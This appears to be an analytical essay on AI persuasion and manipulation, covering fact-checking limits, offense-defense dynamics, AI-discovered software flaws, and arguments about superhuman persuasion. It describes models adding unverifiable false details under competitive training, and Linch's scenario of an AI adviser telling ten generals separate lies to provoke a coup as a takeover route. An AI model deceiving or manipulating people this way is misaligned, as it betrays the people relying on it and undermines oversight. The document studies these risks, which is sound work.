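A typical conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI contains about 37 claims. A person who spent five minutes checking each one would need about three hours. An AI checker would be much faster, but the manipulator would still decide how many claims there are to check.

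Lies are harder to correct when each person hears a different one. A single correction can serve a million people who were all told the same lie, but if an AI tells each of them a different lie in a private chat, each correction helps only one person, and somebody has to discover the lie first.

Spot checks give listeners partial protection. If one in ten of a speaker's claims is false, checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of finding a falsehood, and the listener can then distrust the rest. The risk of being caught deters a newspaper or a company with a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter the operator of a fake account, who can abandon it and create another.

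More money and better AI for both sides might make matters worse before making them better. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment in attack and defence can favour attack at first and defence later. Software is one of their examples. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently have a probability q of finding any given flaw. On average, the attacker can use 20 × q × (1 − q) flaws that he has found and the defender has missed. This number rises until q reaches one half, then falls.

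| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

Both sides improve equally all the way down the table, yet the attacker does best in the middle.

Computer security in 2026 may be in the phase that favours attackers. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But so many serious flaws came to light in October that people began to call it "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the number of newly discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

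A defence can even help the attacker for a while. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. Other manipulators could similarly learn a new way to fake popularity from a public warning about it before most people had heard the warning.

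A software flaw is gone once users install the repair, but people forget warnings, and new voters come of age every year. If public education is the only defence against manipulation, the phase that favours defence may never arrive. Changes to rules and platforms are more like software repairs. Polymarket's new settlement rule, for instance, protected even traders who had never heard of the trick.

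### Winning at the audience's expense

El and Zou's simulations suggest that evenly matched rivals can cancel each other's gains and still leave the audience worse off. The rises in deception and disinformation quoted earlier are relative, and most started from a low base.

| Content | Misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches (Llama) | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election messages (Qwen) | 5.7% | 7.0% |
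| Social media posts (Qwen) | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts (Llama) | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Competition can reward a model for adding attractive details that its audience can't check. In one experiment, two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained each model on its winning messages. The researchers didn't reward lying, and they instructed the models to stay truthful. Even so, one sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and one post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

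The last row of the table is an exception, because Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Competition for attention therefore doesn't always reward falsehood, although some kind of harmful content increased in nine cases out of ten. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 56% of comparisons (520 of 925). So at least some of what the models learned from a simulated audience also worked on people.

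AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* extends the worry to competition in general. If one company uses AI to find a cheaper pesticide whose harms are hard to trace, its competitors may have to do the same or go out of business. AI Impacts replies that such pressures would not obviously threaten humanity's survival, and that AI might also relieve some of them. For example, countries have less reason to continue an arms race if better information shows them who will win.

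### Could rivals keep up with a superhuman persuader?

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon become much better at influencing people than any human, and that many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover depend on this ability. Linch's "persuasion" includes what is usually called manipulation in this field. Linch has in mind an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy. Such an AI wouldn't need hypnotic phrases or unbeatable arguments.

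One method on Linch's list is changing what people expect others to do, such as by convincing each general that the others support a coup. Suppose none of ten generals would act alone, but each would join the other nine. An AI adviser tells each of them in private that the rest have agreed. If they all believe it, they will all join. They could expose the lie by talking to each other, but each has a strong reason not to discuss a coup with colleagues who may be loyal to the government. By the time a rival heard of the plan, the coup might be over.

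Linch thinks such an AI could also do great harm without taking over, for instance by spreading false beliefs while societies are deciding how to handle advanced AI. But after new evidence in November 2026 about how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could fully automate that research. If full automation came first, progress could be fast enough to make a three-month lead decisive.

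People who expect rivals to keep pace can answer that leaders have always had skilled advisers who wanted something from them. A president hears from generals, officials and donors who contradict each other, and in future each of them will have AI to help expose the others' errors. It is hard to say what an AI could convince the president to do that a gifted human adviser could not. They add that few people in history could win over any audience. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, often in unusual circumstances.

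The current state of AI gives this answer some support. The leading companies have models of similar ability, and within months anyone can download one that is nearly as capable. Tadepalli found no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

Competition protects leaders less if they can no longer judge what their advisers tell them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to believe a persuasive AI, unlike a pushy salesman, and may not notice when it misleads them. The same is true of the trusted assistant that Barnes described. Competing advisers would still help if one of them noticed the error and wanted to report it. But if a president's ten AI advisers all run on the same two models, all ten could miss an error that both models share.
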